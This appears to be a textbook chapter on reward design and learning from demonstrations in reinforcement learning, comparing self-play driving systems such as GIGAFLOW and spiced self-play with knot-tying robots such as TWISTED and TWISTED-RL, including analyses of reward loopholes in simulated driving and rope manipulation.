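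With that much practice, a policy can learn from scratch. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of traffic to merge into one. Cars with 100 million steps of training drove out of their lanes and crashed. After a billion steps they avoided collisions, but only those already close to the open lane got through. After 100 billion steps, or about 90 million km, they all got through reliably.

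The reward is a sum of nine terms.

| Term | What it scores | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Reaching the destination or a waypoint | 1 |
| Collision | Hitting a vehicle or pedestrian | −3 to 0, and −0.1 for each metre per second of speed |
| Off-road | Leaving the road | −3 to 0 |
| Red light | Crossing a stop line on red | −1 to 0 |
| Comfort | Harsh acceleration, braking or steering | −0.1 to 0 per step for each limit exceeded |
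| Lane | Facing along the lane and staying near its centre | Small amounts at every step |
| Speed | Moving along the lane at more than 2.5 m/s | 0.0025 per second |
| Reversing | Driving backwards | −0.0075 to −0.00025 per second |
| Time | Every step on which the car isn't at rest | −0.000025 per second |

Where the table gives a range, each car draws its own weight at the start of an attempt, so the traffic includes cautious drivers, drivers who run red lights and a few who drive against the flow. A car can observe its own weights but not those of other cars, so it has to cope with the others without knowing which kind of driver each one is. Because the policy learns to drive under all these weights, the designer can choose a cautious setting after training.

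GIGAFLOW also randomises the length of road users, from 0.8 to 7 metres, so the same policy controls pedestrians, bicycles and vans. Up to 5 per cent of them occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent sometimes brake hard for no reason. In a fifth of the attempts, none of the traffic lights work.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward minimalistic. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, count nine individually tuned terms in it and describe this kind of design as labour-intensive and brittle. Because the weights are drawn at random, the designer doesn't have to find one perfect combination, but still has to decide which nine things to score and how widely each weight should vary. Some of the design is also outside the reward.

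Because GIGAFLOW discounts future rewards, a car can gain by running a long red light. The discount factor is 0.999 per step of 0.3 seconds, so a ten-second wait just before the destination lowers the value of arriving by about 3 per cent, and a one-minute wait lowers it by about 18 per cent. A car that loses 0.1 points for crossing on red would therefore wait at the short light and run the long one. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues capped red lights at ten seconds in training, so that a car with a substantial penalty never gains by running one. In tests, the trained cars also waited at much longer lights.

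### How good is the self-play driver?

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three benchmarks without training it on any of them, and it beat the previous best score on each. In Waymax, which starts from 44,097 recorded street scenes, it collided in 0.43 per cent of scenes and left the road in another 0.43 per cent. A policy cloned from human driving had rates of 4.59 and 1.11 per cent. The researchers reviewed all 187 of their car's collisions and judged that it could have avoided only five. In most of the others, either the scene began with a collision or one of the benchmark's own cars drove into their car.

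However, the benchmarks define good driving differently. CARLA penalizes running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan doesn't penalize running red lights but takes points off for hard braking. A policy that scores well on both is probably a capable driver, but the scores can't show whether it makes the right trade-offs.

The 3 million km figure needs more caution. Americans drive about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but every car in the GIGAFLOW test was a copy of the same policy at a safe setting, and the researchers had removed the random errors in how the cars respond to their controls. The result shows that the copies can share a road with one another almost perfectly. It is much weaker evidence of how one of them would drive among people, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that all their work was in simulation.

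### The Tartu cars

A team in Estonia built a similar system, which they aimed to put in a real car in Tartu. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) describe training on a detailed map of the city, with a reward much like GIGAFLOW's. Their two policies scored between 17 and 30 out of 100 on three sets of CARLA routes, where GIGAFLOW scored between 92 and 99.

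This wasn't a strict replication. The Tartu policies were about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and hadn't been trained on CARLA's maps. One of them, a Transformer, trained for 57 years of simulated driving, compared with 9,500 years for GIGAFLOW. The low scores therefore don't show that GIGAFLOW's results are wrong. The study is more useful for its account of the failures, because the researchers watched recordings of them.

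The team watched 117 stop-sign violations. In 62 per cent, the car had no other vehicle to deal with. In 24 per cent, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the other 14 per cent, it drove on and created a dangerous situation. The violations probably occurred because the reward included no penalty for failing to stop. The team left it out because the Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, which are much more common there.

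Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 of the red-light violations and estimate that about 84 per cent came from mismatched definitions. In training, the car lost points if any part of it touched the stop line while the light was red. CARLA also counts a violation if the car has already crossed the line but isn't fully inside the junction when the light turns red. A car in that position was following the rule it had learned, and many people watching would have seen nothing wrong.

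The other 16 per cent, or about 18 violations, were true reward hacking. The designers penalised cars for crossing the stop line on red so that they would wait at the light, but the line in the training simulator covered only the lane entering the junction. The car swung into the oncoming lane, went around the end of the line and drove through on red without losing any points.

Making the two definitions match would remove most of the recorded violations, but the car would still use the oncoming lane. To stop that, Sisask and colleagues suggest an extra penalty for driving through a junction on a red light. They can't explain why GIGAFLOW had so few red-light violations, even though it seems to have modelled the lights in much the same way.

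### Habits that people do not share

Some of the Tartu cars' odd behaviour involved no loophole. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line, timed so that they would collide if neither changed speed. No pair collided, so the copies had a reliable way of settling who went first, but it wasn't the one in the traffic code. The car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of the encounters, and hiding the stop lines changed what happened in only one.

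Self-play can produce such habits because several conventions often earn the same reward. Suppose two cars meet on a road with no markings, and each can keep left or right. They pass safely and get 1 point each if they make the same choice, but collide and lose 1 point each if they don't.

| | Other car keeps left | Other car keeps right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep left | 1 | −1 |
| Keep right | −1 | 1 |

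If the other car keeps left with probability q, keeping left earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average, and keeping right earns 1 − 2q. Suppose that early in training the policy happens to keep left 55 per cent of the time. Keeping left then earns 0.1 on average and keeping right loses 0.1, so the policy learns to keep left more often. Because the other car runs a copy of the policy, q rises too and the advantage grows. Training ends with every car on the left and a perfect score, but in a country where people keep right, this policy would crash every time.

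In chess, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a strategy that holds up against the best possible opponent also holds up against a stranger with unusual habits. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that most successes of self-play have come in variants of such games, whereas drivers also benefit from cooperating.

GIGAFLOW's reward includes some driving conventions. For example, a car loses points for facing the wrong way in its lane. This works as long as the designer can turn the convention into a formula. Sisask and colleagues say they have yet to find a general algorithm for deciding whether a car has yielded at a stop line, although a driving examiner can usually tell at a glance. Their reward also had no term for giving way to pedestrians. When a pedestrian was waiting at a crossing, the car stopped in 39 per cent of 64 tests.

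### Copying recorded drivers

Recordings of people contain these conventions without anyone having to write them down. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset has 500,000 training scenes of nine seconds each, which comes to 1,250 hours (52 days) of driving, counting only the car that made each recording. The SMART model learns from such data by predicting each road user's next small movement, much as a language model predicts the next word.

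Cornelisse and colleagues scored realism by comparing simulated road users with recorded ones on speed, acceleration, distance from others and position on the road. A version of SMART trained on the full dataset looked more human than self-play with no human data, scoring 0.755 against 0.680.

A driver cloned from human recordings can look human over a few seconds and still fail to finish a drive. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, attribute the brittleness of cloned drivers to compounding error and the lack of unusual situations in recordings. Cornelisse and colleagues trained a simple clone on 30 hours of data. Its predictions came close to the person's recorded movement 95 per cent of the time, but when it drove, it reached its destination without hitting anything or leaving the road in only 67 per cent of scenes. With 30 minutes of data,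 the two figures were 87 and 37 per cent.

Training on more recordings reduces collisions, but slowly. Cornelisse and colleagues trained SMART on different amounts of data and counted at-fault collisions, in which the car drives into something in front of it. These occurred in 12.5 per cent of scenes with 30 minutes of data, 6.9 per cent with 3 hours and 3.3 per cent with 30 hours. Halving the 30-hour rate to 1.6 per cent took all 52 days of data, about 42 times as much, plus an extra stage of training in simulation.

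Realism scores can also reward the wrong behaviour. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) found in *SPACER* that when sensor errors make a recorded car appear to hit something, simulated cars that repeat the collision score higher. In another scene, the recorded driver turned into a car park, but SPACER's simulated car went straight on. It got a low score for its use of the road even though it didn't touch the kerb.

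### Self-play as the teacher

Self-play can also replace the human expert for a car that drives from camera images. Reinforcement learning from images is very slow, so Rowe and colleagues first trained a small teacher by self-play, using exact positions and speeds instead of pictures. A larger student then drove from simple rendered images, with copies of itself as the other traffic, and the teacher supplied the action it would have taken in each situation the student reached.

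This is DAgger, described earlier, with a program as the expert. The program can label millions of situations, but it has to learn to drive first. Rowe and colleagues trained theirs with a reward that was a weighted sum of terms for things such as collisions and comfort. They then adapted the student's vision to real camera images, without showing the student how people drove.

In HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator, the student had an average driving score of 38.5. The same kind of network trained on human driving scored 35.7, or 38.1 with additional simulated data. The student's average is encouraging for self-play, but in the most difficult category, where robustness matters most, it scored only 21.6 and the network trained on human driving scored 32.5.

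### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues combine self-play with a very small amount of imitation. They call the method spiced self-play because a little human data changes the behaviour of the whole policy. They made the reward as simple as they could: +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise.

They begin by training a clone, τ, on recorded human driving. They then freeze the clone and train a new policy, π, from scratch by self-play, with the loss

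L(θ) = L_PPO(θ) + λ E[D_KL(τ(·|o) ‖ π(·|o))].

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, and training makes L as small as possible. L_PPO is the loss of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and pushes the policy towards actions that lead to higher returns. The second part is a penalty for differing from the clone. E is the average over the observations o that the policy meets as it drives, and λ sets the strength of the penalty, which was 0.075 in the experiments. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the difference between the two sets of action probabilities:

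D_KL(τ ‖ π) = Σ τ(a|o) log(τ(a|o)/π(a|o)),

where the sum is over the possible actions a.

Suppose the clone assigns a probability of 80 per cent to waiting at a junction and 20 per cent to going. If the policy waits 60 per cent of the time, the divergence is 0.8 log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.4) ≈ 0.09. If it waits 10 per cent of the time, the divergence is 1.36, and at 1 per cent it is 3.19. The penalty is therefore small if the policy departs slightly from what people do, but large if it almost never does what they usually do.

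In the unmarked-road example, keeping left and keeping right earn the same reward, so even a weak penalty can decide between them. This may be why so little human data is enough. The car learns to drive from 20 billion steps of self-play, so the clone only has to favour human habits over others that work equally well.

The clone also never controls the car during self-play, so its mistakes don't compound. If the clone favours an action that would lead to a collision, the reward can outweigh the clone's influence. On its own, the clone trained on 30 minutes of data completed 37 per cent of the test scenes safely, compared with 96.8 per cent for the policy trained with that clone as a guide.

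### What the human data improved, and what it cost

Cornelisse and colleagues tested the cars on 10,000 scenes kept out of training. The policy controlled one car, and everyone else followed their recorded paths.

| Training | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Off-road | Reached the goal safely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
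| Spiced self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Spiced self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Thirty minutes of human data reduced at-fault collisions from 2.1 to 0.7 per cent. But the share of drives that left the road more than doubled, so the overall success rate hardly changed. With only ten minutes of data, total collisions rose from 2.7 to 3.9 per cent, and the car succeeded less often than with no human data.

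The comparison in the last column is a little unfair to imitation. Collisions and leaving the road account for at most 5.5 percentage points of its 34.6% failure rate. In the other failures, the car didn't get within two metres of the recorded destination in time, and the self-play cars had trained to do exactly that.

The remaining collisions were also milder. Cornelisse and colleagues estimated how much each at-fault collision would change the car's speed. The risk of serious injury rises substantially when the change is more than 15 miles per hour. The estimated change exceeded that level in 23.3 per cent of the collisions when the car was trained with self-play alone, compared with 2.0 per cent when human data was used.

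Part of the difference was that the spiced car drove more slowly. The self-play car finished its drive in 3.8 seconds on average, because discounting makes an early arrival worth more. The spiced car took 6.4 seconds, left more space and yielded more often at junctions. The reward had no term for driving at a normal pace. A designer could add one, but would first have to notice that it was missing and then decide what a normal pace is in each situation.

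The figure of 30 minutes counts only the recorded driving that the clone learned from. Self-play also used maps, starting positions and destinations from 50,000 recorded scenes. When the researchers used only ten scenes, with the same 30 minutes of driving, at-fault collisions rose to 14 per cent. This scene data is much easier to collect than recordings of good driving, but it still describes where real people were and where they were going.

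### The other cars could not react

Recorded drivers don't brake for the car being tested, wave it through or lose patience with it. The test therefore favours a car that keeps out of the way, and it can't show whether a person would understand what the car was doing. Cornelisse and colleagues say it is still an open question how well these results carry over to real roads.

They also ran a harder test on the 200 scenes in which the car's recorded path most often crossed other people's. They repeated this test with rule-based cars that follow the centre of their lane and keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. These cars react, though not as people would. The table gives the at-fault collision rates.

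| Training | Human driving data | Others follow recordings | Others follow rules and react |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play alone | None | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Spiced self-play | 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 2.7% | No result |

Cornelisse and colleagues write that spiced self-play keeps its lead over both self-play alone and imitation in these scenes. Their figures support the lead over self-play alone when the other cars follow recordings. But the rate for imitation is within the margin of error, about 0.4 points, of the rate for spiced self-play with 30 minutes or 3 hours of data. When the other cars react, 3 hours of human data makes little difference, though 30 hours does help. The claim that a small amount of human data is enough therefore looks stronger in ordinary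 traffic than where drivers have to negotiate.

### A larger model as the guide

Chang and colleagues had earlier used a model trained on the full Waymo dataset as the guide. Their method, SPACeR, uses the divergence in the opposite direction, D_KL(π ‖ τ), which mainly penalizes actions that people rarely take. It raised the realism of self-play from 0.71 to 0.74, close to the 0.77 of the best imitation model they tested. Its policy was about 50 times smaller than that model and ran about 10 times faster, which is useful for simulating traffic.

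With the guide in place, Chang and colleagues could remove the reward for reaching the goal and keep only the penalties for collisions and leaving the road. The behaviour became slightly more realistic. They also tried rewarding each action according to its likelihood under the human-trained model. Without the divergence, the driving was no more realistic than with the ordinary reward. They suggest this is because people drive in many different ways, whereas maximising likelihood favours the most typical action.

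Human guidance may also limit how well a car learns to drive. *TerraZero* (2026) objects that an earlier method of this kind ties the policy to recorded behaviour instead of letting self-play explore beyond it. The worry is reasonable because people speed, tailgate and look at their phones. The penalty in spiced self-play is mild enough that the policy drives far better than its clone, but it still pulls the policy toward common bad habits as well as useful conventions. Cornelisse and colleagues used only data from the expert drivers of Waymo's own vehicles, partly because they could not be sure that other people on the road drove well.

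### Research by companies

Much of this work involves companies. GIGAFLOW comes from Apple and SPACeR from Applied Intuition, which develops software for vehicles. Three of Rowe's co-authors work at the truck company Torc Robotics, and one of Cornelisse's works at the car-parts supplier Valeo. All four papers report results from simulators or recorded data, so readers can't tell from them how these companies train the vehicles they put on the road. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by contrast, presents self-play as the way the company trains its autonomous trucks for rare moments when several hazards combine, such as a car darting in from a slip road just as the vehicle ahead brakes.

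## Knot tying without demonstrations: a clear goal that is hard to reach

People hardly ever argue about whether a rope has an overhand knot in it, though they do argue about whether a car drove well. A short program can check for the knot if it is given the position of every part of the rope. But a robot that moves the rope at random will almost never tie one.

Most roboticists have dealt with this difficulty by using human examples. *Hierarchical Planning for Rope Manipulation using Knot Theory* (Sudry, Jurgenson and colleagues, 2023) introduced TWISTED, which learned to tie knots in simulation without any examples. *TWISTED-RL* (Freund, Jurgenson and colleagues, 2026) kept TWISTED's planner and replaced the part that moves the rope.

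### Forty-seven numbers for one rope

The simulated rope in TWISTED is a chain of 21 stiff links. Its shape takes 47 numbers to describe: seven for the position and orientation of the middle link, and two angles for each of the 20 joints. The gripper holds one link at a time, and weight and friction affect how the rest of the rope follows.

A small error in an action can change how the rope ends up crossing itself. Sudry and colleagues took more than 600,000 actions that had brought the rope from two crossings to three, rounded each one slightly, and ran them again. In 18 per cent of cases the rope ended up with a different arrangement of crossings. Changing the friction altered the result equally often. Even after rounding, there were 14.7 million possible actions, too many to search the way a program searches moves in a board game.

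On a real table, the robot also has to see the rope, which looks much the same along its whole length and covers part of itself at every crossing. In *KnotDLO*, Dinkel, Navaratna and colleagues (2025) stuck green tape on one end so that their software could tell the ends apart. The software still often got the crossings wrong after the second of the three moves in an overhand knot.

### Over and under

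Most of those 47 numbers don't affect whether the rope is knotted. To describe the knot, roboticists view the rope from above, trace it from one end to the other, and number the places where it crosses itself. The trace passes each crossing twice, once on the upper strand and once on the lower. For every crossing, they record which two parts of the rope meet, which is on top, and a sign for whether the lower strand runs from right to left or left to right as you follow the upper one. TWISTED-RL takes this description, known as P-data, from *Representation for knot-tying tasks* by Takamatsu, Morita and colleagues. Two ropes with the same P-data are in the same topological state, even if they bend differently.

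*Learning Topological Motion Primitives for Knot Planning* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses a sequence of three moves to turn a straight rope into an overhand knot. The last column lists what you encounter as you trace the rope.

| Move | Crossings | Over or under, in order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start with a straight rope | 0 | None |
| Twist the rope into a loop | 1 | Over, under |
| Lay the free end over the near side of the loop | 2 | Over, under, under, over |
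| Lift the far side of the loop and lay it over the end | 3 | Over, under, over, under, over, under |

The twist is a Reidemeister move of type I. Type II lays the middle of one segment over another and adds two crossings. Type III, which TWISTED and TWISTED-RL leave out, slides a strand across an existing crossing without changing the number of crossings. These moves come from the mathematics of closed loops and rearrange a knot without turning it into a different one. Tying a knot in a rope requires a free end, so roboticists add the Cross, in which an end goes over or under another part of the rope. The last two moves in the table are both Crosses.

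In mathematics, a knot's crossing number is the smallest number of crossings in any drawing of it. An overhand knot with its ends joined has a crossing number of 3, while a simple loop has 0 because it pulls out straight. Freund and colleagues give this definition, but they count four different states with one crossing, so they must be counting the crossings visible from above. By that count, there are dozens of states with two crossings, more than 500 with three and almost 8,000 with four.

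### Nearly the right shape

A designer who wants a dense reward might score how close the rope is to a picture of the finished knot. Suppose the last move takes the end over the far side of the loop instead of under it. From above, the rope has the same outline as an overhand knot, but the end lies on top and the rope comes undone when pulled. If the mistake changes the height of four of the rope's 22 link ends by 1 cm each, the average distance from the target is 0.18 cm. A perfect overhand knot 10 cm to the left of the target has an average distance of 10 cm, so this reward gives the unknotted rope a much better score.

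Chen and Artzi (2025), in *Knot So Simple*, make the same objection to distance rewards. In KnotGym, their simulated test for rope-handling programs, a program gets a positive reward only when its rope has the same over-and-under code as the rope in a goal picture. They write that they see no obvious way to make this a smooth problem, in which small improvements would earn a little more. Extra reward for each new crossing would favour a tangle over a straight rope, but several hundred wrong three-crossing states would all earn the same extra reward.

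### Waiting for a knot to happen

Knots can form by accident, but a robot has to tie a particular one. Sun, Qin and Li (2025), in *Kinetic Catalysis of Spontaneous Knotting*, put a two-metre string in a 15 cm box and turned the box once a second for ten seconds. The string came out knotted in 40 of 100 trials, counting knots of any kind.

A gripper moving a rope at random on a table produces few tangles, because a random pull is more likely to undo crossings than to add them. When Sudry and colleagues tried to collect training data this way, they got only 27 three-crossing states per hour on each processor core. There are about 500 different three-crossing states, so even if all were equally common, a given one would turn up on a core only about every 19 hours. Some are much rarer than others, and appeared only once in the 1.67 million transitions that the team eventually collected.

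Chen and Artzi's results show how quickly rewards become scarce. They compared random actions with several reinforcement learning methods, each with a million steps of practice. DreamerV3, which learns a model of how its actions change the world, did best on the tasks below.

| Task | Random actions | DreamerV3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untangle two crossings | 11.1% | 93.3% |
| Tie two crossings | 35.9% | 83.2% |
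| Tie three crossings | 2.5% | 16.1% |
| Tie four crossings | 1.4% | 4.1% |

Untangling always has the same goal, and the programs learned to drag one part of the rope until the rest came loose. Tying has many possible goals, and even the policy that succeeded 83 per cent of the time in training did barely better than random actions on new two-crossing goals. KnotGym is easier than real knot tying in one respect, because its rope is a closed loop and every goal is a pattern that can be shaken out, not a true knot.

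Sudry and colleagues tried hindsight experience replay, a standard remedy for sparse rewards in which the learner treats whatever state it reached as if it had been the goal. The policy reliably made one crossing but almost never managed two. It could learn only from states it had already reached, and random actions rarely reached complicated ones.

### TWISTED: save the rope and try again

TWISTED makes the problem smaller by planning the crossings first. Suppose a random movement has a one-in-100 chance of making the right change. The chance of three right changes in a row is then one in a million. But if the robot can recognize each right change, save the rope's state and retry from there, it needs about 300 movements on average.

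The planner works on topological states alone. It lists every sequence of moves that leads from the current state to the goal without ever having more crossings than the goal. To carry out a move, TWISTED uses an inverse model, a neural network that takes the rope's current shape and the next topological state and proposes an action. The action specifies which link to grab, how high to lift it, and where on the table to put it down. TWISTED tries six proposals in the simulator. If one produces the right state, TWISTED goes on to the next move. Otherwise it starts again from one of the rope shapes it has saved. It saves any shape with more crossings than before, even if the crossings are the wrong ones, because another plan might pass through that state.

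Training the inverse model required examples of successful moves, but there were no demonstrations to provide them. Sudry and colleagues had the simulator load a rope shape it had already reached, try 100 random actions from there, and keep those that added crossings. This produced 537 useful transitions per core-hour.

They then gave each method 30 minutes per goal on ten easy goals, meaning goals that had turned up often in the random data. Random search solved two, following a plan with random actions solved four, and replacing the inverse model with the standard reinforcement learning policy solved three. The full system solved all ten. No method solved any of the medium or hard goals. With two hours per goal, TWISTED solved 5 of 18 goals that were missing from its data.

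### TWISTED-RL: learning each move

TWISTED allows one action per move, so it can't shift a strand out of the way first. Its inverse model also takes the whole target state as input, so making a loop in a rope with one crossing and making one in a rope with two are unrelated problems for it.

Freund and colleagues replaced the inverse model with policies trained by reinforcement learning. Each policy receives the positions of the rope's joints and a target move, such as a particular twist, and can take several actions to complete it. An attempt ends when the topological state changes or the actions run out. The reward is +1 for the intended change, 0 for no change and −1 for any other change.

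Training starts with random actions on an untangled rope. Whenever an action produces a rope with more crossings, the program saves that rope as a starting point for practising later moves, so the policy for two crossings never has to start from an untangled rope. Each policy needed 2 million actions, and training took at most four days. TWISTED had collected its data over three weeks, from more than 165 million actions, and discarded over 99 per cent of them.

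### When giving up early pays

Freund and colleagues decided against subtracting a point for every action that fails to make the intended change, because a policy could then do better by ending the attempt early than by continuing to try. The table shows the calculation for attempts of up to ten actions, without discounting.

| Attempt | Reward used | −1 for every unsuccessful action |
| --- | --- | --- |
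| Right change on the first action | 1 | 1 |
| Two adjustments, then the right change | 1 | −1 |
| Four adjustments, then the right change | 1 | −3 |
| Wrong change on the first action | −1 | −1 |
| Ten adjustments and no change | 0 | −10 |

Under the simpler penalty, a robot that can't yet make the move scores best by spoiling the rope at once, which ends the attempt and loses one point. It then never learns what careful adjustment could achieve.

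Freund and colleagues say the optimal policy would be the same under both rewards, but judging by the table, this depends on the move. If a move takes at least four actions, a policy scores higher by spoiling the rope immediately than by succeeding. On the easy goals, the trained policies averaged 2.5 actions per move, so some moves may well take close to four.

The reward they chose has a milder flaw. A policy early in training that gets the right change one time in five and the wrong one otherwise averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while one that nudges the rope harmlessly until time runs out gets 0. As with the parked car, doing nothing useful scores better than trying. The learning algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, gives a bonus for varied actions, which may be why the policies didn't end up just nudging the rope. Freund and colleagues leave other rewards to future work. The goal was clear, but designing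 the reward still took some of the care that driving rewards need.

### Sixty-one per cent against zero

The team tested four ways of dividing the work among policies. The table compares TWISTED with a single policy for everything and with the best version, which has a separate policy for each number of crossings. Every goal had a 30-minute limit unless the table lists a different one.

| Goals | TWISTED | One policy | One per number of crossings |
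| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three crossings, easy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Three crossings, medium | 0% | 28% | 44% |
| Three crossings, medium, one hour | 0% | 46% | 62% |
| Three crossings, hard | 0% | 38% | 46% |
| Three crossings, mixed | 0% | 43% | 61% |
| Four crossings | 10% | 24% | 26% |

The improvement on three crossings is large, though the mixed set exaggerates it. Freund and colleagues chose that set's 30 goals from states that appeared at most 150 times in TWISTED's data, where TWISTED should do worst. They also chose the best of their four versions by its scores on these same tests, but even the worst version reached 35 per cent on the mixed set.

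The four-crossing result is weaker. It covers ten goals with five runs each, so the success rates of 26 and 10 per cent represent 13 and 5 successes in 50 runs. The goals were the ten most common four-crossing states, which probably explains why TWISTED did better on them than on rare three-crossing states. TWISTED-RL can tie the overhand and figure-eight knots, among others.

### Does a robot need to be shown?

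All of this happened in a simulator, where the gripper floats freely instead of being attached to an arm and the rope's exact position is known. The planner also tries out its actions in the same simulator that judges the result. A robot with a real rope can't restore the half-tied knot after a bad pull, and it must determine from a camera image whether it has reached the goal. The topological test also doesn't measure tightness, so a knot can have all the right crossings and still be too loose to hold anything.

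Dinkel and colleagues got a real robot arm to tie an overhand knot without demonstrations or training. Their program tracks the rope with a camera and calculates where to grasp it and where to put it down. It completed the first move in 15 of 16 trials, the second in 13 of those 15, and the third in 8 of those 13, for an overall success rate of 50 per cent. They list rates of 38 to 66 per cent for earlier learning methods, but the comparison is rough because the equipment differed. The program ties only one knot, from a rope that starts in a symmetrical curve. People who already knew how to tie the knot chose which points to grasp, so the program's geometry includes much of the information a demonstration would have provided.

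Planning knots without examples also predates TWISTED. Saha and Isto (2006) described a planner that tied bowlines, neckties and shoelace bows in simulation, with a topological state as its goal. Yan and colleagues thought such searches required too much computation, and used human examples to narrow them.

So robots can learn to tie knots without being shown how, at least in simulation. Knot theory made this possible by dividing one almost unreachable reward into several that a robot could reach by practice. Few household tasks have a comparable theory. Demonstrations also remain an easy way to avoid most of the search, and *RoboHitch* (2026) still relies on them for hitch knots. In Yan and colleagues' system, a person demonstrates a move by clicking on three points in a picture of the rope, and such demonstrations made a sampled movement up to 100 times as likely to succeed as a random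 one.

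## Knot tying from demonstrations: adapting a motion to a new rope

A program that tests for an overhand knot can detect a failed attempt, but it doesn't help the robot decide where to grasp the rope next. A recording of someone tying the knot shows the order of the moves, where the person grasped the rope, and a series of half-finished shapes that random pulling would rarely produce.

But the recording describes only one rope in one position. If the end of the rope is 5 cm further left, a robot that repeats the recorded motion will close its gripper and miss the rope. Shifting the whole path 5 cm to the left fixes this only if the rest of the rope has moved by the same amount. If the loop is also wider and the far end curls the other way, no single shift will work.

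### Repeating one knot at ten times the speed

One way to avoid having to adapt the motion is to start with the rope in the same place every time. Van den Berg, Miller and colleagues (2010), in *Superhuman performance of surgical tasks by robots*, guided a pair of surgical robot arms by hand through a two-handed knot several times. They extracted one smooth path from the recordings, then had the arms follow it at gradually increasing speeds.

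The program has to line up corresponding moments in the recordings before it averages the positions, because no two recordings have the same timing. If the gripper rounds a loop after two seconds in one recording and after three in another, averaging the positions at each instant produces a path that cuts across the loop.

Following the same path ten times as fast requires 100 times the acceleration, so flaws in the arms' motors and joints matter far more. To correct for them, the robots used a form of iterative learning control, which runs the motion, measures how far the arms strayed from the path, and adjusts the commands for the next run. The final motions were smoother than the human-guided ones and 7 to 10 times faster than the best of them. The speedup is relative to people pushing the robot arms around, who were probably slower than a surgeon working with bare hands.

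The robots had no vision, and the learned motion worked only from the starting arrangement used in training. They also corrected their distance from a path, which is a proxy for a good knot, so if the thread slipped, the arms could follow the path perfectly without tying a knot.

### Warping the space around the rope

In *A Geometry-Based Approach for Learning from Demonstrations for Manipulation*, Schulman, Ho and colleagues adapt the demonstrated path to a new rope. They compare their method to teaching children to tie shoelaces, which people do by example rather than by listing every state the laces might be in.

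A person first guides the robot through the knot, and the robot's sensors record the rope as a point cloud, a set of points in three dimensions. When the robot meets a new rope, a program looks for a smooth function f that carries the points of the old rope onto those of the new one. Abbeel (2015), in *Thin-Plate Splines and Learning to Manipulate from Demonstrations*, a talk on this approach, names the kind of function involved. A thin-plate spline is the f that minimises

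Σ ‖f(pᵢ) − qᵢ‖² + λ ∫ ‖D²f(x)‖² dx,

where pᵢ is a point on the demonstrated rope and qᵢ is the matching point on the new one. The sum penalises a poor fit. D²f stands for the second derivatives of f, which are large where the warp bends sharply, so the integral penalises bending. The weight λ sets the balance between the two. If it is too large, the warped rope misses the real one, and if it is too small, the space between the points may buckle. Schulman and colleagues use a modified criterion that they designed to produce sensible gripper motions.

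The point clouds don't come with labels showing which points match, so the program alternates between estimating the matches and fitting the warp.

Since f is defined everywhere, not only on the rope, the program can apply it to the gripper's path too. Suppose the new loop is one and a half times as wide as the old one and lies 5 cm further away. The warp f(x, y) = (1.5x, y + 5) fits this change. A gripper that moved from (2, 0) to (12, 4) in the demonstration now moves from (3, 5) to (18, 9). The stretch is the same everywhere, so the warp's second derivatives are zero and it incurs no penalty for bending. The program also turns the gripper to match how f rotates the space around it.

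An overhand knot takes three such steps. Before each one, the robot compares the rope with all the recorded ropes, picks the closest match, warps the path recorded with it to fit the current rope, and carries it out. Because each comparison uses the rope as it currently lies, the robot can recover from some mistakes. In the full conference paper, *Generalization in robotic manipulation through the use of non-rigid registration* (2013), a two-armed PR2 robot tied five types of knot. Schulman and colleagues' summary calls the tying reliable and the number of demonstrations very small, but gives no success rate.

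A warp that doesn't fold space can bend a rope, but it can't add or remove a crossing. If a bad move leaves the rope with a crossing that none of the demonstrations has, even the best warp will match some strands wrongly. The arm may also be unable to reach part of the warped path. If it stays within a centimetre of the path instead, it may still fail, because an error that small might put the rope's end on the wrong side of a strand.

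The designers still wrote the error measure by hand, including the trade-off between fit and smoothness. But it applies to shapes in general, so they didn't need a new one for each of the five knots.

### Finding the same point on another rope

Sundaresan, Grannen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rope Manipulation Policies Using Dense Object Descriptors*, trained a neural network to recognise individual points along a rope. For each pixel on the rope, the network produces a list of 16 numbers, called a descriptor. Training makes a point's descriptors similar across images, whatever the rope's shape, and different from those of other points.

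Points on a real rope are hard to tell apart, so the team trained the network on 3,600 images of a simulated rope, which took about an hour to generate. They didn't need to simulate accurately how a rope moves when pulled, because the network only had to recognise points. Some earlier methods that learned how a rope moves needed tens of hours of data from a real robot.

A person then demonstrated two actions on a rope that already had a loop in it. The first placed one side of the loop over the rope's end, and the second pulled the end to tighten the knot. On a new rope, the robot used the descriptors to find the matching points and performed the same two actions. It tied the knot in 33 of 50 trials.

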